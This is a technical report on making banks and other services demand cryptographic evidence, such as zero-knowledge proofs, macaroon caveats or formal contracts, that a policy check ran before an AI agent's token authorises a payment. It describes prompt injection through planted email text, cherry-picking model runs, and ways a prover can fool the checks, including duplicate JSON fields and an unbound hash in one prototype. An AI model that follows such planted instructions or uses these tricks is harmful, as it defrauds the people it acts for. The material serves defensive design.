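# Requiring a proof of computation before an AI agent's token authorises a high-risk action

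## Tokens, high-risk actions and evidence about a computation

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps on someone's behalf, such as reading mail, querying a database or calling another company's service. When the service controls access to something valuable, the agent presents a token, which is a signed data object that shows what the agent may do. The service, called the relying party, receives the request and decides whether to carry out the action. It contains an enforcement point, the component that can still stop the action just before it happens.

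A proof requirement adds a condition to that decision. The relying party accepts the token for a particular action only if it comes with valid, fresh evidence that a named computation ran, such as a policy check, a safety filter or a particular model. The token formats follow published standards, but proposals for the added condition are much newer. Most are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that their authors submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols) and that expire within six months. None of these drafts is an adopted standard.

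In a hypothetical case, a company's accounts agent asks a bank to pay 48,000 euros to a new supplier. The company has a program that matches each payment against its invoices, screens the payee and returns "pass" or "fail". The bank cannot see the invoices, so it wants evidence that this program ran on this payment and returned "pass" within the last 300 seconds.

### What the bank checks today

Suppose the bank offers payments through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common convention for agents to call outside tools. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, a family of protocols that let a user authorise a program to act for them at another service without giving it their password. The agent's client software first calls the bank without a token. The bank returns an HTTP 401 error and the location of a metadata document, which identifies the authorization server that issues tokens.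 The client opens that server's page in the user's browser and specifies that the token is for the bank's service. Once the user agrees, the client receives an access token and attaches it to every later request.

The bank should also name the required scope when it refuses the call. A scope is a short string, such as `files:read`, that identifies a class of permission. If the agent later tries something its token does not cover, the bank should return a 403 error listing the missing scopes, and the client can then ask the authorization server for a broader token.

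All of this is optional in MCP. Tools that run as a local process on the agent's machine should skip the OAuth exchange and take their credentials from the environment, so these checks don't apply to a good deal of agent activity.

The token itself is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a small signed record made of named fields. Bertocci (2021), in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, an IETF proposed standard, fixes the fields and the checks. Applied to the bank, they come to this:

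| Check | What the bank learns if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Type | The object is an access token and not some other signed record, such as a login token |
| Issuer | The token names the authorization server that the bank expects |
| Signature | That server's key signed the token, and nobody has altered it since |
| Audience | The issuer meant the token for this bank's service |
| Expiry | The token is still within its lifetime |
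| Scope | The issuer granted this class of action, for example making payments |

The profile requires every check except the one on scope. For scope, Bertocci recommends that the service combine what the token grants with any other contextual information it has, and leaves the details of that decision outside the specification. The service can therefore require a proof as one more input to the decision.

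A bank that cares about the last 300 seconds learns very little from the expiry check. The validation rules require only that the expiry time has not passed, and they set no upper limit on a token's lifetime. The sample token in the profile expires about 245 days after it is issued, though this is presumably an illustration and not advice.

### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. According to the security notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026), attackers may find a token in the client's storage or in the caches and logs of the server that received it.

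Binding a token to a cryptographic key makes the token harder to use if stolen. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) describe the mechanism in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an IETF proposed standard. The client holds a private key and a matching public key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key when it issues the token. For each request, the client signs a small record with the private key. The record contains the request's HTTP method and address, a creation time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short fingerprint that changes if the token changes). The bank checks that the record was signed with the private key that matches the token's public key. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce this record. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that services use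 this mechanism or a comparable one.

The "proof" in the mechanism's name is proof that the sender holds a key, not proof of a computation, and it covers little of the request. The signed record leaves out the message body, which in a typical payment interface contains the amount and the payee. The same record would therefore fit a payment of 48,000 euros to the supplier and one of 48,000 euros to a fraudster, provided that both requests go to the same address. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the mechanism simple. They regard the encrypted connection as enough protection for the contents in many setups, and they allow deployments to add further signed fields. Evidence about a payment needs such a field, normally an action digest, which is a hash of the complete requested action in an agreed encoding.

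A second limit, which matters more for agents, is that an attacker who can run code inside the client does not need to steal the key, because the client will sign new records for as long as it is online. A legitimate user can misuse the mechanism too. In the standard's example, a bank employee signs records in advance on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. An unpredictable value from the server blocks this. An agent misled by hostile text resembles the compromised client, because it holds the right key and token but sends well-formed requests for the wrong thing.

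### What the checks leave open

Even if the token passes every check in the table and the key matches, the 48,000 euros can still be paid wrongly in fairly ordinary ways. The agent may have skipped the invoice-matching program, perhaps because an email it read contained planted instructions to treat the invoice as approved. The program may have run on an earlier version of the payment, before someone changed the supplier's account number. Or somebody may have replaced the program with an old release, or with a stub that returns "pass" for everything. The bank can receive the same token in each case. It checks the issuer's permission and the sender's key, and neither depends on whether or how the program ran inside the company.

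Narrower tokens help with part of this. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that issuers limit a token to particular actions on particular resources and that services verify the limit on every request. An issuer could even limit a token to one payment of one amount to one account, which would catch a later change of account number. The token would still show only that the issuer agreed. If the issuer required the invoice check before agreeing, it would have to establish that the program ran, and the bank would have to trust that the issuer had done so properly.

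Some newer proposals put evidence into the token. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft by employees of Alibaba and Cisco, defines a token with a field named "evidence". That version of the draft was due to expire on 17 September 2026. The field holds a record, signed by the authorization server, of the wording the user saw on the consent screen, the button click that confirmed it and the time. This record is useful in a dispute as evidence that a person agreed to something, but it is not evidence about a program's run. The token also carries a reference to a policy, which the service that receives the token evaluates itself. The service can check the draft's sample rule, a purchase limit of 50, because the amount is in the request, but a bank that has no invoices cannot check invoice matching this way.

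Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, come closer to a proof requirement. They address the interval between a policy decision and the action it is meant to cover. During that interval, evidence can expire, a new policy version can come into force, and an approval may cover only an earlier draft of the action. They place the decisive check at the last point where a system can still refuse the action, which they call the execution boundary and this report calls the enforcement point. Policies at that boundary can impose evidence obligations. Each obligation resolves to valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only "valid" counts in favour of the action, so a missing result blocks a payment just as a bad one does.

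It is uncertain how far these results can be relied on. Wu and colleagues all work for a security vendor, and their software covers only one type of financial transfer. It gave the specified outcome in 34 fixed test cases and in 15 further checks on changed inputs and on the life cycle of a permission. They present these results as a sign that the specified rules can run, and explicitly do not claim that the software is ready for production. They also stress that "valid" describes the evidence under the declared rules and does not guarantee anything about the outside world. A forged invoice would therefore pass if every field matched the payment.

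A proof requirement is justified mainly where the relying party lacks the data or the program to run the check itself. If the bank can run a check on its own machine, it should, and it then needs no evidence from the company. For example, it can screen a payee against a sanctions list if the company gives it the payee's name. To match invoices itself, however, the bank would need access to the company's invoices and would have to operate and update a separate matching program for each business customer.

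A simpler alternative is for the company to sign a statement that the check passed. Banks often accept customers' assurances, and this one may be enough for small payments. But the statement is only as reliable as the process that holds the signing key. If a misled agent can call that process, it can obtain a signed statement for a check that never ran. Better evidence has to tie the "pass" to the program and to the payment in a way that the agent cannot obtain just by requesting it.

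### Which actions are high-consequence

Evidence takes time and money to produce, so a relying party needs a rule for when to demand it. Wu and colleagues give financial transfers, infrastructure changes, software deployments, disclosures of information and the operation of physical devices as examples of high-risk actions. This list is a reasonable start, but it sorts actions by type, so a transfer of 12 euros falls in the same category as one of 48,000 euros.

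As a working definition, an action is high-consequence if nobody can reliably undo its effects and either the possible loss exceeds a limit the relying party has set or the harm falls on people who had no part in the request. This term is proposed here for deciding cases and does not come from any of the standards.

The payment to the new supplier clearly qualifies as high-risk. Once the recipient has moved the money on, recovering it depends on luck and other people's cooperation, and 48,000 euros is above any limit a cautious bank would set for an unattended agent. Deleting the only copy of a customer database also qualifies, partly because the customers bear some of the harm. A transfer of several million euros between two accounts of the same company may not qualify, since the company can send the money back.

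An administrator can withdraw an access right in seconds, but that doesn't undo any copying of files that happened in the meantime. The definition of a high-risk action must therefore depend on the action's effects rather than on whether the setting it changes can be reversed.

The relying party has to classify the specific request, including its amount and payee, because the tool name and token scope are the same for small and large payments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows this, since a server may decide which scopes a call needs from that call's arguments. Any limit on payments made without evidence has to apply to a running total for each payee or each period. Otherwise, an agent that cannot send 48,000 euros without evidence might send 4,800 euros ten times.

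### Where the idea comes from

The prover is the party that produces the evidence, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In the payment case, the prover is the company's system that runs the matching program, and the verifier is the bank or a service that checks on the bank's behalf. The agent does not have to be either one. It can carry the evidence from the prover to the verifier without being trusted, as long as it cannot alter the evidence unnoticed.

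*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes this division of labour for a computer that receives a program from a source it does not trust. The receiving machine publishes a safety policy, and the supplier must send a proof that the program adheres to it. The machine checks the proof before running the program. The check is quick and requires no cryptography or outside party. Finding the proof is the hard part, and it falls to the supplier, who wants the program to run and is better placed to know why it is safe.

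Two years later, Appel and Felten (1999) applied the same arrangement to access control in *Proof-carrying authentication*. Their framework uses higher-order logic, a formal language expressive enough to describe several existing systems for certificates and identities. Because the logic is so expressive, no general procedure can decide, for every request, whether the policies and credentials permit it. A server therefore cannot count on working out the answer itself. Checking a finished proof is still simple, so users submit a proof with each request and the server only has to verify it. The approach later became known as proof-carrying authorization, since it determines what someone may do more than who they are.

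A proof requirement for agents keeps the same arrangement but changes what is proved. Necula's proof shows that a program obeys a safety policy whenever it runs, and Appel and Felten's shows what follows from a set of policies and credentials. The bank needs evidence about a single execution, namely that this program, run on this payment, returned "pass". The saving is also different, because the company gets the answer by running the program, without having to search for anything, and the bank doesn't have to do the work or have access to the invoices.

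The other change is that the evidence expires. A proof that a program is safe holds for as long as the program and the policy stay the same. It will also remain true that the matching program returned "pass" at 10:02, but that result becomes less useful to the bank over time. By noon the company may have paid the invoice through another channel, or the supplier's name may have appeared on a sanctions list. Wu and colleagues observe that a sufficiently expressive authorization logic could represent time limits on evidence, though the general models do not prescribe them. The bank in the example sets its limit at 300 seconds, after which the company must run the program again.

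## What the proof has to state

The bank has to know what claim the evidence supports before it can decide how old the evidence may be. Suppose the company sends a valid cryptographic proof that "the program with this hash returned 'pass'". The quoted words are the statement, which is the exact claim that the evidence supports, including its public values. This statement doesn't refer to any payment, so the bank could verify the proof and still learn nothing about the 48,000 euros. The program may have returned "pass" on an unrelated invoice.

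The word "proof" doesn't specify what has to be shown either. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026), a paper from the vendor Ond Holdings, uses it for a stored record of an action, with its approvals and receipts, that a reviewer can replay later. Such a record is useful to an auditor, but it can be complete and unaltered even if nobody should have allowed the payment it describes.

### Five claims about an agent

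People tend to confuse at least five different claims with one another when they talk about proving that an agent behaved properly. The table lists the public values that each claim needs before the bank can use it.

| Claim | Public values in the statement | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| A policy check returned "allow" | Policy and version, action digest, result | The invoice-matching program returned "pass" for this payment |
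| A safety filter ran on this text | Filter and version, hash of the text, verdict | A filter for planted instructions ran on the supplier's email |
| A named model produced this output | Hash of the model, hash of the input, output, random seed | The company's approved model wrote the payment order |
| This data came from that server | Server's name or key, the data or its hash, time | The account number came from the supplier's own website |
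| A whole agent run followed given code | Hash of the program, public input, output | The company's payment agent ran unmodified from the email to the payment order |

If a policy check returned "allow" for this payment, the payment satisfies the coded rules on the data the program received. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) points out that a valid proof can accompany a wrong decision if the coded policy differs from the one the organisation intended. Suppose the company requires two approvals for any payment above 25,000 euros, but a programmer applies the limit to each line of an invoice instead of to the total. An invoice with two lines of 24,000 euros then passes with one approval and a valid proof.

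The proof has to state the safety filter's verdict as well as the fact that it ran on a text, because the filter may have run and raised an alarm. The bank also needs evidence that the agent's model read the same text. Otherwise the company could filter a clean copy of the email and give the original to the agent. Filters also miss some attacks. If a filter misses 5 of every 100 texts that contain planted instructions, the company can still produce a valid proof for each of those 5, because the filter did run on them and return "clean".

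Proof that a named model produced an output rules out a cheaper or altered model, provided the statement being proved includes a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The output can still be wrong. For example, a fraudster might hide a line of text containing a new account number in the supplier's email. The approved model reads the line, treats it as the supplier's instruction and writes a payment order to the fraudster's account. The proof still verifies, because the unaltered model did produce the order.

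Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can give many different outputs. A prover that wants a particular answer can run the model 50 times and prove only the run that gives it. To prevent this, the statement being proved has to include the random seed, and someone other than the prover has to choose that seed.

Other evidence shows where data came from. *ZK-Agent*, a small open-source project by jstinhw, uses such evidence to pay rewards for software fixes. It relies on the notification emails that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, already sends and signs. A contributor proves from these emails that a maintainer merged their change and closed the issue, and then collects the reward. The proof establishes that GitHub sent the emails, but the scheme depends on the maintainer to judge whether the change fixes the fault. In the payment case, requiring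 the account number to come from the supplier's own website would stop the fraud in the hidden text. It would fail if the fraudster had altered the website too, or if strangers could post comments on the page.

The broadest claim covers a whole agent run. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose proving the whole run to establish an agent's identity. They use a zkVM, a proof system that proves the execution of an ordinary compiled program. The verifier receives a commitment to the program (a short value that fixes the code), the public input, the output and the proof. A valid proof shows that, for some private input, the program produces that output from that public input. Lin and colleagues use the commitment as the agent's identifier, so changing the code changes the identity.

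If the agent's code always runs the invoice check before it proposes a payment, a valid proof shows the bank that this run included the check. But the statement allows any private input, including the planted email. If the program calls a language model on another company's server to decide what to do, the model's reply is also an input. The proof then covers what the program did with the reply, but not which model wrote it.

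Lin and colleagues also want to establish that the right person operated the agent, by comparing a biometric sample with a stored template. A proof can show that the program made the comparison, but it can't show that a sensor had just captured the sample from a living person. Every correction to the code also produces a new commitment, which the bank has to approve before the next payment.

For the supplier payment, the bank should ask for the policy check first, because it tests the payment itself rather than how the agent arrived at it. An agent that follows the hidden text will propose the fraudster's account number. The matching program compares that number with the supplier's record and returns "fail". This works only if the agent cannot edit the supplier's record. Otherwise, a planted instruction could lead it to change the record first.

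### The relation for a policy check

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, writing in *Frontiers in Computer Science* in September 2026, give a formal version of the policy-check claim. They use a zero-knowledge proof, with which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The public statement has six parts:

`x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)`

| Value | Definition | Payment example |
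|---|---|---|
| `id` | Commitment to the agent's secret key | The company's accounts agent |
| `h_q` | Hash of the encoded request | Tool, operation, account to debit, amount, payee |
| `h_c` | Hash of the encoded context | Whether the payee is new, whether this is a live or a test system |
| `pid` | Hash of the policy's code and version | Invoice-matching rules, version 12 |
| `n` | Nonce, an unpredictable value used once | A value for this request only |
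| `t` | Time or validity period | 10:02 |

The hash `h_q` serves as the action digest. The prover also has private data, called the witness: the agent's secret key `sk`, the random value `r` that went into the commitment, private attributes such as the invoices, and the request and context in full. The relation is a yes-or-no test on the public statement and the witness together. It holds if four conditions are all true:

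```
BindPrincipal:  CommitID(sk, r) = id
BindRequest:    H_q(Encode(request)) = h_q
BindContext:    H_c(Encode(context)) = h_c
SatisfyPolicy:  P(attributes, request, context) = 1
```

Here `P` is the policy `pid` identifies, and the value 1 means the policy allows the request. The proof shows that the prover knows a witness for which all four conditions hold with the values in `x`. The bank checks the proof against `x` and never sees the invoices.

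The bank has to compute `h_q` from the payment it is about to make, compare `id` with the agent that holds the token, and look up `pid` in its own list of acceptable policies. If it instead accepts the six values from the agent without these checks, it may verify a correct proof about somebody else's payment.

The design can reveal context that the company wants to keep private. The commitment in `id` includes a random value, but the definitions of `h_q` and `h_c` do not. If the context consists of a few yes-or-no facts, anyone who sees `h_c` can hash every combination and find the one that matches. This hardly matters for the payment details, which the bank needs anyway. Including a random value in each hash would prevent this guessing.

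### The payment with one condition missing

Each condition blocks a particular misuse, which is easiest to see by removing them one at a time.

Without BindPrincipal, the proof doesn't require an agent to hold the key that belongs to `id`. Suppose the policy lets the accounts agent pay suppliers up to 50,000 euros and the marketing agent up to 1,000, and both can read the invoices. The marketing agent, misled by an email, writes the accounts agent's identifier into the statement. It then proves the other three conditions, which it can do without the accounts agent's key.

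Without BindRequest, the proof shows only that the policy allows some request, and the bank cannot tell which. The agent could take a genuine invoice for 12 euros, prove that it matches, and attach the proof to a payment of 48,000 euros to a fraudster. This is probably the most damaging omission, because a company of any size always has a genuine small invoice available.

BindContext matters when the policy depends on circumstances outside the request. For example, the company may require a phone call to the supplier before it pays a new account. If the statement omits the context, the prover can evaluate the policy as though the bank had paid this account for years, in which case the policy doesn't require the call. The action digest doesn't reveal the false context, because the request is the same either way. With `h_c` in the statement, the bank can hash the context it knows, including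 the fact that it has never paid this account, and reject a proof with a different value. For facts that only the company knows, `h_c` only records what the prover claimed.

Wang's work suggests which facts belong in the context. For each action, the system records facts such as who owns the destination, whether outsiders can see the destination, whether anyone can reverse the action and whether an approval can really stop it. On a benchmark of 96 action traces, the system made worse decisions about which actions to allow or send for review when Wang removed this information. This is weak evidence because the benchmark is small and belongs to the vendor, but it is consistent with the payment example.

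Without SatisfyPolicy, the proof shows only that the holder of a key committed to a payment and a context. An ordinary digital signature shows the same thing with far less computation. The company could also produce a valid proof for a payment that has no invoice.

A less obvious failure occurs if the statement includes `pid` but the proof evaluates a different policy. Suppose version 12 of the rules added a check for changed account numbers. A prover could avoid that check by running version 11 and writing version 12's identifier into the statement. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández therefore require the circuit, the fixed set of equations that the proof covers, to evaluate the policy that `pid` identifies. The bank needs a reliable link between each policy version and its verification key, the public data that identifies the circuit a proof is about.

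None of the four conditions uses the nonce or the time, but the statement has to include both. Otherwise an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof, and the bank's check for repeated nonces would not detect the reuse.

All of this assumes that nobody can produce a valid proof without a witness. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández say this depends on two assumptions, that the proof system is sound and that the circuit correctly expresses the relation. They leave the complete security proofs to later work. The second assumption is the main concern in practice, as their prototype shows.

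### Two encodings of one payment

A hash function works on bytes, and there are many ways to write a payment as bytes. These two records describe the same one:

```
{"amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"A-1107"}
{"payee":"A-1107","currency":"EUR","amount":48000}
```

The order of the fields and the format of the amount differ, so the two hashes will not match. If the company hashes the first record and the bank hashes the second, the bank will refuse a legitimate payment, which is annoying but a safe way to fail.

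The dangerous kind is a single record with two readings:

```
{"amount":"48.00","amount":"48000.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"A-1107"}
```

When a field appears twice, some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. The company's matching program may read 48 euros and return "pass", while the bank's software reads 48,000 euros and pays. Both programs hash the same bytes, so the digests match and the proof verifies.

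A canonical encoding gives each action exactly one byte string and never gives two actions the same one. The model of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández requires such an encoding for both the request and the context. For payments, it might fix the order of the fields, write the amount as a whole number of cents and reject any record with a repeated or unknown field. The bank should then pay from the values it decodes from the canonical bytes. If it hashes one copy of the request and pays from another, the payment it makes may not be the one it hashed.

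The encoding also has to be complete. If it leaves out the account to debit, an attacker can change that account without changing the digest. It also has to include default values. If a bank treats a missing execution date as "today", it has to write the actual date into the record before computing the hash, or the same digest will refer to a different payment tomorrow.

In the model, the request consists of a domain, a tool, an operation, a resource and arguments. The domain labels the hash's purpose, so that nobody can pass off the hash of a context or a policy as the hash of a request. Requests and contexts vary in length, which is a problem because a circuit has a fixed size. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest two remedies for the context but have implemented neither. One is a fixed-length record with a standard null value in the empty slots, and the other is a hash function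 that takes in data block by block, which adds equations for each block.

### The prototype and its missing hash

Their prototype implements part of the relation. They wrote the circuit in Circom, a language for such circuits, and used Groth16, a proof system with short proofs. A gateway built with FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, verifies each proof and keeps the list of used nonces. The public statement contains only `(id, h_plan, n, t)`, where `h_plan` is a hash of the agent's whole plan. It omits the context and the policy identifier.

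The circuit has 531 constraints, which are the individual equations that a valid witness has to satisfy. On a desktop computer with an eight-core AMD processor, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández measured these averages over 20 runs:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepare the witness | 62 ms |
| Produce the proof | 352 ms |
| Verify the proof | 309 ms |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

The times include starting a new Node.js process for every command, so they are a poor measure of the cryptography. *Poseidon* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2021) reports 43 ms to prove and 1.2 ms to verify a circuit of 276 constraints on an older desktop, with a different software library. Most of the 309 ms is therefore probably startup time, which a gateway could avoid by keeping the verifier in memory. On either set of figures, a circuit this small adds well under a second to a payment.

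What the 531 constraints contain matters more. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández list three conditions for the prototype: the agent's secret matches `id`, the SHA-256 hash of the plan equals `h_plan`, and the attributes and plan satisfy the policy. SHA-256 consists of operations on single bits, which take many constraints to express as equations over large numbers. Grassi and colleagues designed Poseidon, the hash function the prototype uses for `id`, to need fewer. For a proof with 30 hashes in a row, they report 826,020 constraints with SHA-256 and 7,290 with Poseidon, or about 27,500 and 243 per hash.

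A single SHA-256 hash would thus need about 52 times as many constraints as the whole prototype has. The circuit has room for only one or two Poseidon hashes and a small policy. Signal counts from circomlib, the standard library of Circom components, suggest the same. Its SHA-256 component declares 512 signals for each message block and 256 for the result, while the whole prototype has 537 wires, the values that its equations connect. This comparison is looser because the Circom compiler can remove redundant signals.

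Judging by the size of the circuit, the prototype almost certainly computes the plan's hash outside the circuit and passes in the result. If so, the proof does not establish the condition on the hash. A dishonest prover could give the policy the figures for a 12-euro invoice, enter the hash of a 48,000-euro plan as `h_plan`, and obtain a valid proof, which is the misuse that BindRequest should prevent.

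The gateway can repair some of this. If it receives the plan, it can compute the hash itself and compare it with `h_plan`, which detects a plan swapped after the proof was made. It would also have to check that the policy's figures came from the same plan. It can do so only if it has those figures, and then it could often apply the policy itself. The binding between the proof and the payment would then depend on the gateway's own code.

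The designers could bring the hash into the circuit in two ways, both of which add fairly little computation. They could replace SHA-256 with Poseidon for the plan, which takes a few hundred constraints for a short record, and have the bank compute the same hash. Or they could keep SHA-256 and accept a circuit of roughly 30,000 constraints for a short plan. Grassi and colleagues noted in 2021 that the fastest proof systems could already handle programs with millions of such operations within a few seconds. A bank that receives such a proof should ask for the circuit's source code and find the line that ties the policy's inputs to the action digest.

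Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe the prototype as a demonstration of feasibility and list further gaps. Nobody independent has audited the circuit. A future quantum computer could break Groth16, which also requires a setup procedure that users have to trust. Any change to the policy means compiling the circuit again, which would be awkward for a rule that the company adjusts every week. The single hash covers the whole plan, whereas the formal model separates the resource from the action. The proof also does not tie the payment that the gateway authorises to the payment the software finally executes.

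Chains of agents are another open problem. If the accounts agent hands the payment to a second agent, the second agent's proof covers its own request but not the authority it received. Every agent in the chain would also have to prove that its permissions are no wider than those of the agent before it, and the relation has no condition for this yet.

### Proving that a contract stays true

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) instead require the agent to prove that its next action will keep an agreed set of conditions true, whatever happens while the action runs. The proof is written in Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check every step. As in Necula's proof-carrying code, one side produces the proof and the other checks it.

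In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros including fees, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock. It can act on the world only through the tools the contract provides, such as one for booking hotels, and every tool call needs a proof.

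Each tool comes with a model of its effects, a description of every state that may arise during a call. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. For a tool with input `i`, when the agent can see the information `v`, the obligation is roughly this:

```
For every active state s that looks like v and satisfies the contract:
   the model allows at least one state s' for this call, and
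   every state s' that the model allows also satisfies the contract.
```

The agent may not see everything, so the proof has to cover every state compatible with what it sees. The model must also allow at least one state. If it allowed none for some call, the claim about "every state" would be vacuously true, because there would be no state to check, and the agent could get an unsafe call through.

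Suppose the company and the bank agree that payments to suppliers added this month may not exceed 60,000 euros in total, including fees. The company has committed 10,000 euros so far, and the model of the payment tool allows a fee of up to 25 euros. After a payment of 48,000 euros the total is at most 58,025 euros, so a proof exists. A further payment of 4,800 euros could bring the total to more than 62,000 euros, so no proof exists for it. The agent cannot get around the limit by splitting a payment, because the total is part of the state. If another system can spend from the same budget, the model has to allow for that too, or the proof covers too few cases.

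This is a stronger claim than "the check ran and returned 'pass'", because it concerns the effects of the action. Requiring proof of it also stops some deceived agents. In the travel example, an email contains an instruction to send the passport to an unapproved address. The agent tries to obey, but it cannot prove that the contract would stay true, so the Airlock rejects the call. The Airlock does not need to detect the planted instruction, and it does not need any information about the agent's model.

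A policy engine, the usual alternative, decides each request itself, so its rules have to be simple enough for a program to decide immediately. The Airlock only checks a proof, so the contract can contain any condition the parties can state precisely, much as in Appel and Felten's scheme for access control. Someone still has to write the contract and models of the tools in a formal language, which Ciliberto and colleagues concede is a substantial task. They hope that reusable modules for common operations such as payments will reduce it.

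The guarantee holds in the world only as far as the models are accurate. If the bank charges a 40-euro fee and the model allows 25, the agent can prove that the contract stays true and still break it. Ciliberto and colleagues say that the parties have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. Some judgements, such as hotel ratings, can't be captured by a formula, so the parties agree in advance on a particular AI model and prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth under the contract. In the example, the agent asks for a second rating of a hotel that scored 5 and receives the recorded 5 again. This stops the agent from running the model many times and keeping the best answer, but a hotel with misleading photographs could still get an 8.

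The two designs also differ in who has to see the data. In the relation of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, the company keeps the invoices private and the bank sees hashes. In a proof-carrying contract, the Airlock reads the state to work out the obligation, and the contract can hide parts of that state from the agent. A bank without access to the invoices could not run the Airlock for invoice matching, so the company and the bank would need one that both accept, with access to the invoices and sole control over the payment tool. For a plain spending limit, the bank already has the figures and can do the sum itself.

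## How a token carries the requirement and how a request is checked

Once the bank has decided which statement a payment needs, somebody has to record that requirement where the agent can read it but not remove it. There are four options: a condition inside the token, a rule in the bank's policy, a message the bank returns when it refuses a payment, and a check by the authorization server before it issues the token. The choice determines who can set the requirement and whether the bank sees the evidence itself or only another party's assurance that it was good.

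### A condition inside the token

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, but from which nobody can remove one. The construction uses HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute or check it. The bank keeps a root key `K` and hashes the token's identifier with it. Whoever adds a caveat hashes its text, using the current signature as the key, and puts the result in place of the old signature:

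```
sig0 = HMAC(K, id)
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "amount <= 50,000 EUR")
```

An agent that receives `sig1` cannot compute `sig0` from it, so it cannot present the token without the limit. The bank can recompute the whole chain from `K`.

The bank can check an amount by itself. A third-party caveat covers a condition that the bank cannot check, and it holds only if another service confirms it. Birgisson and colleagues mention virus scanning and abuse detection as examples. For the supplier payment, suppose that the company already has a macaroon from the bank, and that its treasury system wants to stop the company's own agent from paying without the invoice check. The treasury system relies on a proof-checking service, which verifies evidence on behalf of others. The exchange then runs as follows:

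1. The treasury system creates a random key `cK`. It encrypts `cK` and the condition ("invoice-matching rules, version 12, returned 'pass'") so that only the checking service can read them. The result is the caveat identifier `cId`.
2. It encrypts `cK` a second time, with the macaroon's current signature as the key, which gives `vId`. It adds `cId` and `vId` to the macaroon, updates the signature and hands the macaroon to the agent.
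3. The agent prepares the payment, and the company runs the matching program. The agent sends `cId` and the evidence to the checking service.
4. The service decrypts `cId`, verifies the evidence and issues a discharge, which is a second macaroon built from `cK`. It adds caveats of its own, here the action digest and an expiry time 60 seconds away.
5. The agent binds the discharge to the main macaroon by hashing the two signatures together, and sends both with the payment.
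6. The bank recomputes the main chain, decrypts `vId` to recover `cK`, recomputes the discharge's chain, and compares the digest and the time with the payment in front of it.

In symbols, with `::` for joining two strings:

```
vId   = Encrypt(sig1, cK)
sig2  = HMAC(sig1, vId :: cId)            (main macaroon)

d0    = HMAC(cK, cId)
d1    = HMAC(d0, "action digest = 5e1c...")
d2    = HMAC(d1, "time < 10:04")          (discharge)

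bound = Hash(d2 :: sig2)
```

The action digest added in step 4 ties the discharge to the payment. The binding in step 5 does not, because the agent may use one macaroon for many payments, but it stops another service that receives the discharge from reusing it with a macaroon of its own.

The bank needs no agreement with the checking service and cannot read the condition. This suits a company that wants to restrain its own agent without involving the bank. But it does not protect the bank from the company, because the treasury system chose `cK` and can use it to make a discharge without running anything. A bank that wants the check for its own protection has to add the caveat when it creates the macaroon, choose `cK` itself and name a service it trusts. Even then, it receives only the service's keyed hash, not the proof.

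Only the bank can check an ordinary macaroon, because only the bank has `K`, but Birgisson and colleagues outline a variant that uses public keys. Madden (2024), in a talk also called *Macaroons*, shows how to combine macaroons and their discharges with OAuth tokens. He lists the lack of a standard as one reason not to use macaroons.

The macaroon format leaves the wording of the condition to the parties. A standard field would have to name the program, its version and the required result. A limited search in October 2026 found no specification whose token has such a field, though several recent proposals come close to this. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) lets a token list prerequisites, but these are other permissions. In its banking policy, an agent may send money only if it already holds a valid token for reading the balance, but it need not have read the balance or run a program on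 it. The token in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) contains a hash of the action, the policy version and a hash of the data behind the decision, but doesn't name a program. It stops working if those data change before the agent uses it. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that the user consented.

### A rule in the bank's policy

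The bank can keep the requirement in its own policy and use the token only to find the evidence. Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance*, an Internet-Draft from employees of JPMorgan Chase, Oracle, Telefónica and Aryaka. They addressed it to SPICE, an IETF working group on digital credentials, which has not adopted it. This version expired on 19 September 2026.

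They want to detect an agent that claims to use an approved model but runs a cheaper or altered one. After each model run, the agent's system adds an entry to a log. The entry contains hashes of the model, the input and the output, the time, and either a cryptographic proof or a quote from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program and can sign a report of what is running. The token has three fields that point to the log:

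| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `inference_root` | Merkle root of the log, a single hash computed from the hashes of all entries |
| `inference_proof_type` | Main kind of evidence, such as a named proof system or a TEE (optional) |
| `inference_registry` | Address of the log |

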